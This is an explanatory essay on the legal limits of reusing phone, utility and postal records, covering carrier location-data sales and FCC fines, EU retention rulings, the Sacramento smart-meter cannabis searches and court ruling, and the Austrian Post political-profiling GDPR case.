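The reform ended the daily delivery of everyone's records, but two-step searches still covered many people. In 2018 the NSA had orders for 11 targets and received about 434 million records, including duplicates, involving some 19 million phone numbers.

That June the agency announced it was deleting every record it had received under the new system since 2015, because phone companies had sent some it had no authority to receive. It found another such problem in October and shut the program down in early 2019. Congress let the legal authority expire in March 2020.

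In February 2020, the oversight board found that the reformed program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI new information. After one, agents checked on a person and took no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. These are poor results for the money and for the number of people whose records the agency received, though counting reports may undervalue searches that rule out a suspected link.

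### How carriers sold customers' locations

A warrant requirement for police does not stop a phone company from selling location data to someone else. For years, the major US carriers sold access to their customers' locations to companies called aggregators, which resold it to businesses offering services such as roadside assistance. The carriers relied mostly on contracts requiring those businesses to get each customer's consent.

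One buyer was Securus, which provides phone service to prisons and jails. It used the data in a tool that let police locate almost any cell phone within seconds. Users had to upload a document showing their legal authority, but Securus did not check whether the document was genuine.

Cory Hutcheson, the sheriff of Mississippi County, Missouri, used the tool thousands of times between 2014 and 2017. His targets included a judge and state highway patrol officers. He uploaded documents such as his health insurance policy and pages from a training manual instead of court orders. He later pleaded guilty to federal charges and went to prison for six months.

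The data had passed from the carrier to an aggregator, then to another intermediary, then to Securus and finally to the sheriff. Each company could cite a promise from the next, but none of them asked for consent from the people he was tracking. Senator Wyden and *The New York Times* made the practice public in May 2018, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, opened an investigation.

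The FCC decided that the carriers had broken a federal law that requires them to protect customer information. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists the fines the FCC issued in 2024: about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint.

### What the Supreme Court decided about the fines

The carriers paid and then challenged the fines, arguing among other things that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial before the agency could punish them. One appeals court agreed and threw out AT&T's fine, while two others upheld the rest.

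On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the FCC may issue orders fining carriers without a jury, because the orders do not bind a carrier to pay. If a carrier refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it must prove the whole case to a jury that gives no deference to the FCC's findings. Until then, the carrier owes no interest or penalty, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the justices described the orders as statements of the agency's views.

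The decision settled how the FCC can punish a carrier, but not whether carriers may sell location data. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the rest of the Court about jury trials but dissented because he would have returned the money to the carriers, who had believed they had to pay it.

The FCC won the case, but its fines may now be a weaker deterrent. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. If it never does, they pay nothing. Some will still pay to avoid a trial or bad publicity, and the carriers told the Court that none of them wants to defy its main regulator.

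Government agencies can also buy location data, and *Chatrie* does not address whether they need a warrant to do so. In an undated press release, *Wyden, Espaillat and 70 Democrats Call for Investigation of ICE, DHS*, Senator Ron Wyden's office accuses immigration authorities of resuming such purchases. The Homeland Security inspector general had found the earlier purchases illegal, and the program had shut down in 2023.

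### Europe's rule that companies erase the data

American law mostly regulates who can get phone records, while European Union law also limits how long companies can keep them. Under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, a phone company must erase or anonymize traffic data, such as who called whom and when, once it no longer needs the data to carry the communication. It may keep what it needs for billing until the customer can no longer dispute the bill, and it can use the data for marketing only with consent. Keeping call records for decades, as AT&T has, would be very hard to justify under these rules.

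But the directive lets governments make exceptions for security and policing. In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the EU required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. Companies would then hold many records only because police might want them later.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, because it covered the entire population, including people with no link to crime. In 2016 the court ruled that member states could not impose the same kind of general retention to fight crime, though they could require companies to keep data on particular groups or places linked to serious crime.

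Governments kept pressing, and the court allowed some exceptions. In 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious, genuine threat to national security. It has been more permissive about IP addresses, and in 2024 it allowed their general retention even for investigating minor offenses such as online copyright infringement, if companies store them in a way that prevents precise conclusions about people's private lives.

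The court has not made such an exception for call and location records in ordinary criminal cases, however serious. In 2022 it ruled, in a case brought by Graham Dwyer, that even a murder investigation does not justify keeping everyone's records. An Irish jury had convicted Dwyer of murder partly on the basis of retained phone data. Ireland's courts upheld his conviction despite the ruling, much as American courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

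Police cannot recover a record that a company has erased, even with a judge's approval. Targeted retention helps only if officials can guess in advance where a crime will happen or who will commit it. The rule protects people who never come under suspicion, but it hurts victims of crimes that the missing records might have helped solve.

Governments are still trying to restore wider retention. In a June 2025 roadmap on police access to data, the European Commission announced an assessment of new EU-wide retention rules. Germany's governing parties agreed that year to require internet companies to keep IP addresses for three months. The German plan is much closer to what the court has allowed than a duty to keep everyone's call and location records would be.

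## Level of detail: electricity meter readings

The Supreme Court protected phone-location records partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. How much an electricity record reveals depends heavily on how often the utility reads the meter. A utility that reads it once a month learns how much electricity a household used, while one that reads it every second can often tell when someone boiled a kettle.

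A smart meter measures usage at regular intervals and sends the readings to the utility automatically. The ACLU's *Call Logs?*, an older article about California utilities, reports that smart meters can collect up to 3,000 readings a month from a home, or about one every 15 minutes. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District uses hourly readings, which its meters transmit every four hours, according to its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025). Frequent readings let a utility charge more at busy times of day, notice power failures and look for theft.

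### How software separates appliances

An analyst can use a home's total power draw to estimate which appliances are running, without going inside. The engineer George Hart described the basic method in *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* (1992). It works because many appliances change the total by a characteristic amount when they switch on or off.

| Time | New total load | Change | Likely cause |
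|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 200 watts | +120 | Refrigerator starts |
| 7:05 | 1,700 watts | +1,500 | Kettle goes on |
| 7:08 | 200 watts | −1,500 | Kettle goes off |
| 7:20 | 80 watts | −120 | Refrigerator stops |

The software first looks for sudden changes in the load. It then pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size, so it treats the two changes of 1,500 watts as one appliance that ran for three minutes. It compares the size, length and timing of each load with those of known appliances. A 1,500-watt load that lasts three minutes at breakfast is probably a kettle, while a 120-watt load that comes and goes all day and night is probably a refrigerator. Multiplying power by time gives the energy each one used, which is 75 watt-hours for the kettle and 40 for the refrigerator.

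Written as an equation, the problem is:

total load = background load + (power of appliance 1 × its state) + (power of appliance 2 × its state) + …

Each state is 1 when the appliance is on and 0 when it is off. The software has only the total and must estimate everything on the right side of the equation. Twenty appliances can be on or off in more than a million combinations, and many of these produce nearly the same total. Washing machines and heat pumps are even harder to estimate because they run at several power levels.

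Early results were modest. *REDD* (Kolter and Johnson, 2011) presents detailed recordings from several American homes and tests a standard statistical model on them. The model assigned 64.5% of the energy to the right appliance in the data used for training, but only 47.7% in new data. Neural networks later did much better. *Sequence-to-Point Learning with Neural Networks for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) reports a network that reduced two standard measures of error by 84% and 92% compared with an earlier method. These methods use readings taken seconds apart, which is much more detail than most utilities collect.

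### What each interval reveals

With a 15-minute interval, the utility in the example would get one reading of 125 watt-hours for 7:00 to 7:15, the same as if a 500-watt heater had run the whole time. The hourly reading would be 195 watt-hours, and the kettle would be impossible to pick out.

| Interval | Readings in 30 days | What an analyst may be able to infer |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 2,592,000 | Individual appliances, and sometimes what is on television |
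| 15 minutes | 2,880 | When people are home, when they sleep and when they use large appliances |
| One hour | 720 | Daily routines, and equipment that runs for hours |
| One month | 1 | Unusually high or low usage, or a long absence |

*Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (Greveler, Justus and Loehr, 2012) describes how electricity readings can identify a film playing on a television. Some televisions use more power for bright scenes than for dark ones, so a film produces a recognizable sequence of loads. With readings every two seconds, about five minutes of viewing could be enough to identify the film, if other appliances did not interfere. The finding has little bearing on a utility that collects hourly data.

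Telling whether anyone is home takes less detail. *Household Occupancy Monitoring Using Electricity Meters* (Kleiminger, Beckel and Santini, 2015) reports 83% to 94% accuracy at this in a handful of Swiss homes. Those figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because people are home most of the time and a program that always guessed "home" would also be right quite often.

In *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data*, Beckel, Sadamori and colleagues (2014) used half-hourly readings from 4,232 Irish households to estimate facts about the residents, their homes and their appliances. The estimates were over 70% accurate for many characteristics and over 80% accurate for some. As with phone records, they trained the models on households for which they already knew these facts.

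Longer intervals therefore hide brief events much better than they hide routines. Lamps that run for 12 hours every day show up clearly in hourly readings. SMUD says that its meters cannot identify devices and that anyone interpreting the readings is making "deductive guesses." It also says that the opposing side's expert, Stephen Wicker, had previously said that readings more than half an hour apart did not invade privacy. That is a fair criticism of Wicker, but police asked SMUD to check hourly readings for lighting schedules because they thought those schedules indicated a particular activity inside the home.

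### Naperville's 15-minute readings

The leading American decision on smart meters is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville*, issued by a federal appeals court in 2018. Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility. The city installed meters that recorded usage every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. A residents' group argued that this was an unreasonable search.

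The appeals court agreed that collecting the readings was a search. It compared the meters to the thermal imager in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which police had pointed at a house to detect heat from marijuana lamps. The Supreme Court had ruled that using the imager was a search because it revealed details of the home that police could otherwise have learned only by going in. The appeals court considered 15-minute readings at least as revealing, since they can show when people are away, when they sleep and which appliances they use.

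Naperville also invoked the third-party doctrine. The court answered that there was no third party, because the city itself collected the data. Citing *Carpenter*, it added that people do not choose to share a minute-by-minute account of their life at home by having electricity there.

The residents still lost, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility's staff collected the readings to run the grid, not to find evidence of crime, and the risk of prosecution was small. The meters reduced costs and helped the utility restore power and offer prices that varied by time of day. Naperville had also promised not to give customers' data to police without a warrant or court order.

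The judges limited their ruling to those facts and said their conclusion could change if the city collected readings more often, or if police or officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. A utility could therefore make a reasonable search unreasonable by changing who may use the readings, even if the meters stayed the same. Sacramento's utility had been sharing customer data with police for about four years by then.

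### How Sacramento police searched for growers

In about 2014, a Sacramento police captain arranged for SMUD to help find illegal indoor cannabis farms. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) argues that police who wait for complaints may discover a farm only after a violent crime or an electrical fire. According to an expert report the city filed, nearly 97% of the city's investigations into illegal growing began with SMUD's data. This figure doesn't measure how often the data led police to the right home.

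From July 2023, the searches worked like this:

1. About every three months, a civilian police employee asked SMUD, one zip code at a time, for every home using at least 2,800 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month.
2. SMUD sent the names, addresses and previous month's usage of all those customers.
3. The employee removed homes outside the city and returned the list.
4. SMUD checked the remaining homes for a 12- or 18-hour pattern of use. Indoor growers commonly light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12.
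5. SMUD sent back the homes that had such a pattern.

Police generally sent a letter to homes on the final list that used less than 8,000 kWh. It warned customers that their property might have been used to grow marijuana illegally and gave them 30 days to correct any violation. If a home used more, officers usually investigated further without sending a letter, and they applied for a warrant if they found probable cause.

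The order of these steps exposed far more people than the search required. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025) contains a log of the requests. The city accepted the log as evidence, but SMUD did not. According to its entries for the last two rounds of 2023, few homes passed the final check.

| | Requested in July | Requested in October |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses SMUD sent to police | 10,238 | 1,282 |
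| Addresses left after police trimmed the list | 4,807 | 500 |
| Addresses with a lighting pattern | 4 | 10 |

In the summer round, SMUD gave police about 2,560 addresses for each one that turned out to have a lighting pattern. The list was probably so long because air conditioning can push an ordinary home over the threshold in a hot month. Police removed more than half of the addresses because those homes were outside their jurisdiction. When a SMUD analyst sent the final four addresses, he called them the "lucky winners."

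SMUD already had the hourly readings and could have checked them before sending anything. Police would then have received 14 city addresses from the two rounds instead of 11,520 entries. SMUD would still have searched everyone's usage, but thousands of customers' names would never have reached the police.

Police lowered the threshold from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 5,000 in 2015, 4,000 in some requests in 2017, and eventually 2,800. The City of Sacramento says they did so because growers had switched to more efficient equipment to avoid detection. Each reduction could help catch those growers, but it also drew in more households that were not growing anything. EFF reports that one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh in the previous month. EFF counts more than 33,000 tips to police over the decade.

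In the early years, SMUD's staff did much of the work of identifying suspects, and by mid-2016 the utility was telling police which customers it thought were committing crimes. The EFF log describes a June 2016 response that listed 222 addresses, all labeled "growing." On another list from that spring, someone had written "16+ lights." An officer who had asked for homes above 5,000 kWh told SMUD it could lower the threshold if the results would still "almost guarantee a grow," and left the choice to SMUD.

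### What happened to people on the lists

Alfonso Nguyen's electricity usage was high for medical reasons. Nguyen (2025), in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate*, swears that nobody in his household has ever grown cannabis. He has a spinal cord injury and charges an electric wheelchair at home. His body cannot regulate its temperature properly, so he runs heating or air conditioning almost constantly.

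On May 29, 2020, two Sacramento County sheriff's deputies came to Nguyen's gate. One said that SMUD had reported high usage, accused him of growing marijuana and demanded to search the house. When Nguyen refused to let them in without a warrant, the deputy put his hand over his holstered gun, called him a liar and threatened to come back and arrest him. SMUD first denied giving the sheriff's office Nguyen's data, then admitted it a few days later. A few years earlier, a deputy had pushed past Nguyen without a warrant, searched his home and found nothing.

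The residents who sued also presented evidence that the searches targeted Asian customers. EFF quotes SMUD analysts who called one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian" and another because "multiple Asians have reported there." Police sent warning letters only in English and Chinese. EFF also says on its case page that an analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighborhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before asking for more information about the remaining people.

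SMUD denies any scheme to target Asian customers. It says the email about "multiple Asians" was part of a conversation that began with a tip describing the suspects as Asian, so the analyst was only corroborating the tip. It also questions whether a text message in evidence is authentic, and says there is no proof that anyone edited the list by ethnicity.

The tip plausibly explains that one email, but not the choice of languages for the letters. The city issued nearly $100 million in fines to property owners in two years, and EFF says that more than 85% of the fines went to owners of Asian descent. That share alone doesn't show whether police singled people out, because nobody knows the ethnicity of the growers they missed. But because nearly all investigations started from SMUD's data, any bias in how staff chose homes would have carried through to the fines. The judge did not have to resolve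 this dispute, since neither legal claim was for discrimination.

### Why the court stopped the searches

The court decided the case under two California statutes. Section 8381 of the Public Utilities Code requires publicly owned electricity utilities to keep customers' usage data confidential, with exceptions that include disclosures required by law. SMUD and the city said section 7927.410 of the Government Code, part of the state's public records law, required these disclosures. That section generally prevents the release of utility customers' names, addresses and usage through public records requests, but it makes an exception when a law enforcement agency requests them in connection with an "ongoing investigation."

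The city argued that it was always investigating illegal growing across Sacramento. It called the searches proactive and said courts should read the exception broadly because the public records law favors disclosure. But legislators wrote that law so the public could see what government agencies do, and the city was using it to obtain private information about the public.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang rejected the argument on November 20, 2025. Police had repeatedly requested data on whole zip codes, hoping to find evidence of unreported crimes. EFF quotes her as saying that this "is not an ongoing investigation." An investigation in this sense starts with some reason to think that a particular crime has happened. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2017, when it held that automatically scanning every passing license plate was not an investigation because the police were not looking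 into any particular crime.

SMUD also relied on its request form, which had the words "ongoing investigation" preprinted on it. Every officer who used the form therefore claimed to have an investigation, whether or not one existed. Judge Chang found that SMUD knew these requests reflected only the city's general interest in enforcing marijuana laws. The form also seems to have mattered little in practice. According to the EFF log, in July 2017 an analyst sent an officer the results for several zip codes and asked for a new copy of the form, adding, "I need it to say you are requesting all the high users."

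Judge Chang did not accept SMUD's other defenses either. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), SMUD argued that it owned the data, that it had a First Amendment right to search it, and that customers had consented. The consent argument was especially weak. SMUD's *Privacy policy* promises not to release private information without written consent, except when reasonably required for business needs such as billing and running the grid. SMUD points out that the full policy also mentions police requests and that bills link to it. But customers cannot choose another electricity company. They could switch to an analog meter for a setup fee of about $145 and $14 a month, and only about 700 had one, compared with some 750,000 smart meters in use.

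### Monthly totals and the constitutional claim

The residents lost their other claim, that the searches violated the California Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. Judge Chang held that a monthly total does not reveal a household's habits, so customers cannot reasonably expect it to stay private.

The City of Sacramento's main precedent was *People v. Stanley* (1999). A utility had put a meter on a pole to measure the electricity going to a house where police suspected theft and marijuana growing. A California appeals court found no privacy interest in the amount, because the figure could not show whether the power was used to fire pottery or to grow orchids or marijuana. The city made the same argument about its lists, saying the totals revealed little because the lists also included large homes and homes with heated pools or electric heating.

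Police used the totals to choose homes, even though high usage can have innocent explanations. The total determined whose name went to the police and whose usage pattern SMUD then examined. For homes on the final list, it determined whether the customer got a letter or an investigation. The deputy at Nguyen's gate treated high usage as evidence of a crime. An ambiguous figure can do more harm than a precise one because someone has to rule out the innocent explanations. In Nguyen's case, deputies tried to do that by searching his house.

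The ruling is weakest on the lighting patterns. A monthly total can't show a 12-hour pattern, so SMUD had to examine more detailed readings. EFF objects that the court overlooked the fact that SMUD searched this data at the request of police and told them what it found. The city replies that it never received the hourly readings and that a 12-hour cycle reveals nothing meaningful about how people live in a home. But police wanted to know about the cycle because it suggested that someone was running grow lights inside. In *Kyllo*, police used a thermal imager to answer nearly the same question, and the Supreme Court called that a search. *Stanley* was decided two years before *Kyllo*, and the utility in that case measured only how much power was reaching the house.

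*Naperville* would not necessarily have changed the result. It interpreted the federal Constitution, does not bind California courts, and concerned 15-minute readings held by the city itself. Sacramento's lawyers stressed that the city and SMUD are separate bodies and that police received only totals. They also argued that even if this was a search, it was reasonable under *Naperville*. That argument is hard to accept, because the *Naperville* court relied on the fact that the utility did not give police the readings without a warrant or court order.

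### What the order leaves open

Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated January 8, describes SMUD's violation narrowly, as answering requests that were made on its preprinted form and also covered zip codes on a regular cycle. The court's accompanying *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) is somewhat broader. It requires SMUD to stop giving any law enforcement agency zip-code lists under the investigation exception unless there is an "ongoing investigation," and to report within 60 days what it had done to comply.

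The order does not define that phrase. If police got a tip about one grow house and asked for a list of every high-usage home in the same zip code, they would have a real investigation, but most of the customers on the list would have no connection to it. EFF reads the ruling as requiring evidence that a particular crime occurred, but even that requirement would leave open how many homes a request may cover.

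Police may also keep asking SMUD for data, because the court denied the petition against the city, which had argued that section 8381 places duties only on the utility. EFF considers this unimportant because SMUD may no longer answer such requests. EFF is right as long as SMUD's staff check each request, which they did not do for about a decade. The city says its police had made no zip-code requests since November 2024, a year before the ruling.

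The order covers only zip-code lists, so police can still ask SMUD about individual customers. Police may have good reason to suspect many of these customers, but the ruling does not require a warrant for such requests. Other agencies and courts also use legal demands to get this data. The ACLU found that San Diego Gas & Electric disclosed the records of more than 4,000 customers in 2012.

The ruling comes from a trial court, so it does not bind judges in other California cases, though it gives other utilities a reason to review what they share. SMUD told the press it would "happily comply" and was glad to stop handling a labor-intensive kind of request. In February 2026, it contested the residents' claim for costs (SMUD, 2026). The next month, the residents' lawyers asked for about $2.1 million in fees, including a 50% increase for the risk and difficulty of the case. The court scheduled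 a hearing on the fees for April 24.

### Water meters and benefit fraud

European welfare agencies have used utility data to look for homes with very low usage, which suggests that nobody lives there. In some countries, a person who lives alone receives a higher benefit than someone who lives with a partner, so a couple can gain by claiming to live at two addresses while leaving one empty.

Belgium moved from individual requests to a bulk search by changing the law. Under a 2012 statute, social inspectors who suspected a false address could ask a utility for that person's consumption. In 2016, the Belgian parliament required utilities to send data without waiting for a request when a household's consumption was at least 80% above or below the average for its declared size. Because parliament openly voted for the new use, the change is not function creep in Koops's sense, but it still puts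 people under suspicion whom no inspector had reason to doubt. The utilities were meant to filter the data first, so that the Belgian agencies, unlike Sacramento's police, would receive data only on the outliers.

A person living alone in the Netherlands typically uses around 50 cubic meters of water a year. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the country's highest court for social security cases, treats seven cubic meters or less as extremely low and presumes that a claimant who uses so little does not live at the address. The claimant then has to offer a convincing explanation, or may lose the benefit and have to repay what the municipality has already paid.

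The Dutch threshold is far below normal use, so it should flag few occupied homes, whereas Sacramento's summer list included thousands of ordinary households. But someone who does live at the address and uses very little water would struggle to rebut the presumption, because it is difficult to document showers taken at a gym or a habit of saving water. A yearly water total contains less detail than a monthly electricity total, yet Dutch courts accept it as evidence of where a person lives.

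## Compatible purposes: postal data turned into consumer scores

Belgium's parliament passed a law before utilities began sending consumption data to welfare inspectors without being asked. A European company without such a law or its customers' consent may still reuse their data if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Austrian Post used delivery records for marketing and sold estimates of people's political leanings. The legal dispute over both practices lasted from 2019 to 2026.

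### The test in Article 6(4)

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR works only if the original purpose is narrow enough to compare with later uses. "Delivering parcels" is narrow enough, but "improving our services" could cover almost anything.

A presentation by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) lists three grounds for a new use: consent, an EU or national law, and compatibility. Consent has to cover the new purpose specifically, and people must be free to refuse. A law has to be a necessary and proportionate way of protecting an important public interest, such as national security or the prosecution of crime. An organization with either one can skip the compatibility test. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least five factors:

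- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive, as health data and political opinions are
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encrypting the data or replacing names with codes

The GDPR does not assign weights to these factors or set a pass mark. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide to the test, explains that the test becomes stricter as the consequences become more serious. An organization that passes generally doesn't need a new legal basis or anyone's permission, but it must still tell people about the new purpose.

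The GDPR's exception for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics requires suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble describes statistical results as aggregate data that isn't used to make decisions about a particular person, so a company can't rely on the exception to put a score in each customer's file.

### Where Austrian Post's data came from

Austrian Post is a listed company, and the government still owned a majority of it when SecurityWeek reported on the case in 2019. It delivered mail and was also licensed to sell addresses to advertisers. Only part of the information it used for marketing came from deliveries.

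| Information about a person | Where it came from | Operational data? |
|---|---|---|
| How often they received parcels | Parcel deliveries | Yes |
| How likely they were to move | Forwarding orders, among other sources | Partly |
| Interest in each party's advertising | Anonymous surveys, demographics and regional election results | No |
| Lifestyle group | Surveys matched to buildings, bought from a supplier | No |

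Austrian Post used surveys, not anyone's mail, to estimate the party scores that got most of the attention. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes the method in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021). From 2017, polling firms asked people anonymously about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in political advertising. Austrian Post divided the population into marketing groups and estimated each group's interest in advertising from five parties. It then gave each named person their group's scores, which ranged from "very low" to "very high", and sold the results to buyers including political parties.

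These scores came from group averages, unlike the phone-based scores that lenders calculate from each person's own behavior. The company's use of parcel counts and forwarding orders was its clearest case of function creep, because it had collected that data to deliver mail.

### Applying the test to parcels and moves

The link between delivery and marketing is weak. A carrier has to know which parcels go to which address, but not which households are likely to respond to an advertisement. If Austrian Post had used the same counts to decide how many vans a district needed, that use would have been much closer to the original purpose of delivering parcels.

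The context also counts against the company. Online shops often choose the carrier for the people who receive parcels. Someone who files a forwarding order wants letters to reach a new home and has little reason to expect the company to use the form for a marketing forecast.

Austrian Post had a better case on the nature of the data and the consequences. A parcel count is not sensitive data under the GDPR, and for most people the result would only be different advertising. Selling the information makes the consequences harder to predict, though, because a debt collector might also want a forecast that someone is about to move.

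Safeguards could not help much. Replacing names with codes protects people when an analyst studies general patterns, but direct mail needs a name and address in the end.

The Federal Administrative Court, the lower of the two administrative courts that heard the case, decided in December 2024 that using parcel data for marketing was incompatible with delivering parcels. Data can therefore fail the compatibility test even if it is not sensitive. 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) reports that the court also found the use of forwarding orders unlawful because people had not consented to it or been clearly informed about it.

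### Why the party scores were illegal

The courts judged the party scores under Article 9, a stricter rule that prohibits organizations from processing data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Austrian Post had not asked for consent, and showing that a new purpose is compatible does not lift the prohibition.

Austrian Post argued that the scores described anonymous groups and were at most an assumption about any individual. It said that if they counted as personal data, publishing election results would be illegal too. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof answered that election results do not name voters, whereas the company had attached a score to each identified person. This made the scores personal data, whether or not they were accurate.

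The company also argued that a political opinion could not "emerge" from data unrelated to the person's own conduct. The court replied that Article 9 protects people from discrimination, which they can suffer because of opinions they are wrongly thought to hold. Political parties had bought the scores, which weakened the company's claim that marketing was a harmless context.

Austrian Post also cited Austrian trade law, which lets address sellers use "marketing classifications". The lower court did not accept this as an exception to Article 9, and the company did not raise the point again on appeal. A statute can replace the compatibility test, but it must meet further conditions to authorize the use of sensitive data.

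### From €18 million to €13 million

The data protection authority opened its investigation on January 8, 2019, after media reports about the scores. That month, according to SecurityWeek, the company said it would delete the party database. In February the authority ordered the company to stop processing the scores without consent, and the high court upheld that ban in 2021.

The Austrian data protection authority fined Österreichische Post separately, in October 2019. The European Data Protection Board's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019) lists violations involving political leanings and the use of package and relocation frequency for direct marketing.

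| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The authority fines Austrian Post | €18 million |
| November 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court ends the penalty proceedings | None |
| December 2024 | The same court decides again after the high court returns the case | €16 million |
| June 2026 | The high court sets the final amount | €13 million |

The lower court threw out the first fine because the authority had not identified anyone at the company who was responsible for the violations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German case in 2023 that authorities do not have to identify such a person, and the lower court followed that ruling in 2024.

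The high court's final judgment upheld the findings on both party scores and parcel frequency and confirmed that the company had been grossly negligent, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. The fine works out at roughly €6 for each of the about 2.2 million people the party scores covered. The judges set a single amount, so no one outside the courts can say how much of it was for the parcel data.

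### Compensation and the right to know who received the data

The case also led people to sue over their own data. One man was offended to learn that Austrian Post had marked him as likely to be interested in advertising from the far-right Freedom Party. He sued for €1,000, although the company had not passed his score to anyone.

Austria's civil courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the claimant had to prove to receive compensation. In May 2023, in *UI v Österreichische Post*, the Court of Justice ruled that a violation of the GDPR is not enough by itself. The person must have suffered harm caused by the violation, but the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. An Austrian regional court had required such a minimum in an earlier case over the party scores, in which it awarded €800, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch.

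The ruling helps people who can prove a small injury, such as distress. It is less useful for someone who received a few extra catalogs because of their parcel count. For most people in the database, a lawsuit would probably cost more than it could bring in.

In the other case, *RW v Österreichische Post*, a man asked the company who had received his data. It answered with categories of recipients, such as mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties. The Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a person who asks is entitled to the recipients' names. The company may give categories instead only if it cannot identify the recipients or can show that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

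People need the names of the companies that received their data to trace it further. Someone who knows only that "advertisers" have their score cannot ask those companies to delete it. But people must request the names to use their right to them, and few would think to ask their postal service which companies it has given their data to.

The authority also fined Austrian Post €9.5 million in September 2021, mainly for refusing to accept such inquiries by email (Post & Parcel, *Austrian Data Protection Authority impose fine of EUR 9.5 million*). In April 2024 the Federal Administrative Court reduced what appears to be the same fine to €500,000.

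### Scores for a handful of homes

Deutsche Post, the German postal company, faced a similar controversy but had a stronger defense. In 2018 the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that one of its subsidiaries had sold data to the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats for the 2017 national election. The parties used it to find areas where they were likely to have supporters.

The underlying information included age, education, purchasing power and car ownership, so it resembled Austrian Post's surveys more than its parcel counts. Deutsche Post said that the scores were not personal data because each covered a small cluster of homes, on average 6.6 households (about 13 people in Germany).

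Averaging over 13 people obscures their individual traits only if those traits differ. If half the residents of a hypothetical cluster support a party, a canvasser learns little about any one of them from that figure, but if the estimate is 95%, the canvasser can make a good guess about everyone there.

Austria's Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, has considered how the law should treat such scores. It distinguished between describing a group and labeling someone as a member of it, and said that whether statistics are anonymous depends on the size of the group, the level of aggregation and the characteristics listed.

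Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024) applies similar reasoning to the lifestyle-group data Austrian Post had bought. The supplier sent one table of scores for buildings, another of people's addresses, and a key for linking them. Austrian Post combined these and recorded a 23.55% probability that one woman was a "post-materialist", a group described as cosmopolitan and critical of society. The company called the scores anonymous geographic criteria, but the court ruled that they became personal data once the company attached them to her name, and that they revealed her presumed beliefs.

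The company's own figure implied about a 76% chance that this label did not fit her. It was still her "dominant" group because every other label was even less likely to fit.

These rulings leave Deutsche Post some room, as long as its scores are attached to clusters of homes rather than names. But a political party that adds the scores to its own list of voters would be doing what Austrian Post did. Even without names, a volunteer who uses the scores to decide which doors to knock on is treating particular households differently. A score for seven homes is therefore in practice about the people in them, although a court may not treat it as personal data until someone explicitly links it to them.

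### The American utility-records exchange

American utility customers had no comparable test to rely on. When someone opens an account for electricity, gas or phone service, the company may check whether they left unpaid bills elsewhere. Many companies do this through the National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange, whose members pool records about their customers. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, manages the database.

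Equifax also sold names and addresses from the exchange to data brokers. Thomson Reuters included such records in CLEAR, a search tool for investigators, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid to use it. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2021 that CLEAR held more than 400 million names, addresses and service records from over 80 utility companies, citing documents that Georgetown University researchers had obtained. Immigrants who avoid official databases still need electricity and water, so their utility accounts can reveal current addresses that driver's license records don't show.

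Each sale looks like a modest extension of the one before. A utility checks an applicant's payment history, a credit bureau uses the address to confirm someone's identity, a broker uses it to help find debtors, and ICE uses it to find people to deport. Under Article 6(4), unless a law or consent covered it, each new use would have to be compared with the utility's reason for collecting the address rather than with the use before it, and ICE's use is very far from that reason.

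American credit-reporting law restricts who can buy a full credit report and for what purpose, but the industry has long treated basic identifying details as exempt. In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed extending the restrictions to those details, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

The supply stopped because of publicity and political pressure. In December 2021 Senator Ron Wyden announced that the exchange had told Equifax to stop selling its members' new customer records. No court had ordered the exchange to do this, so it could reverse the decision. The decision also did not recover the copies that brokers had already bought.

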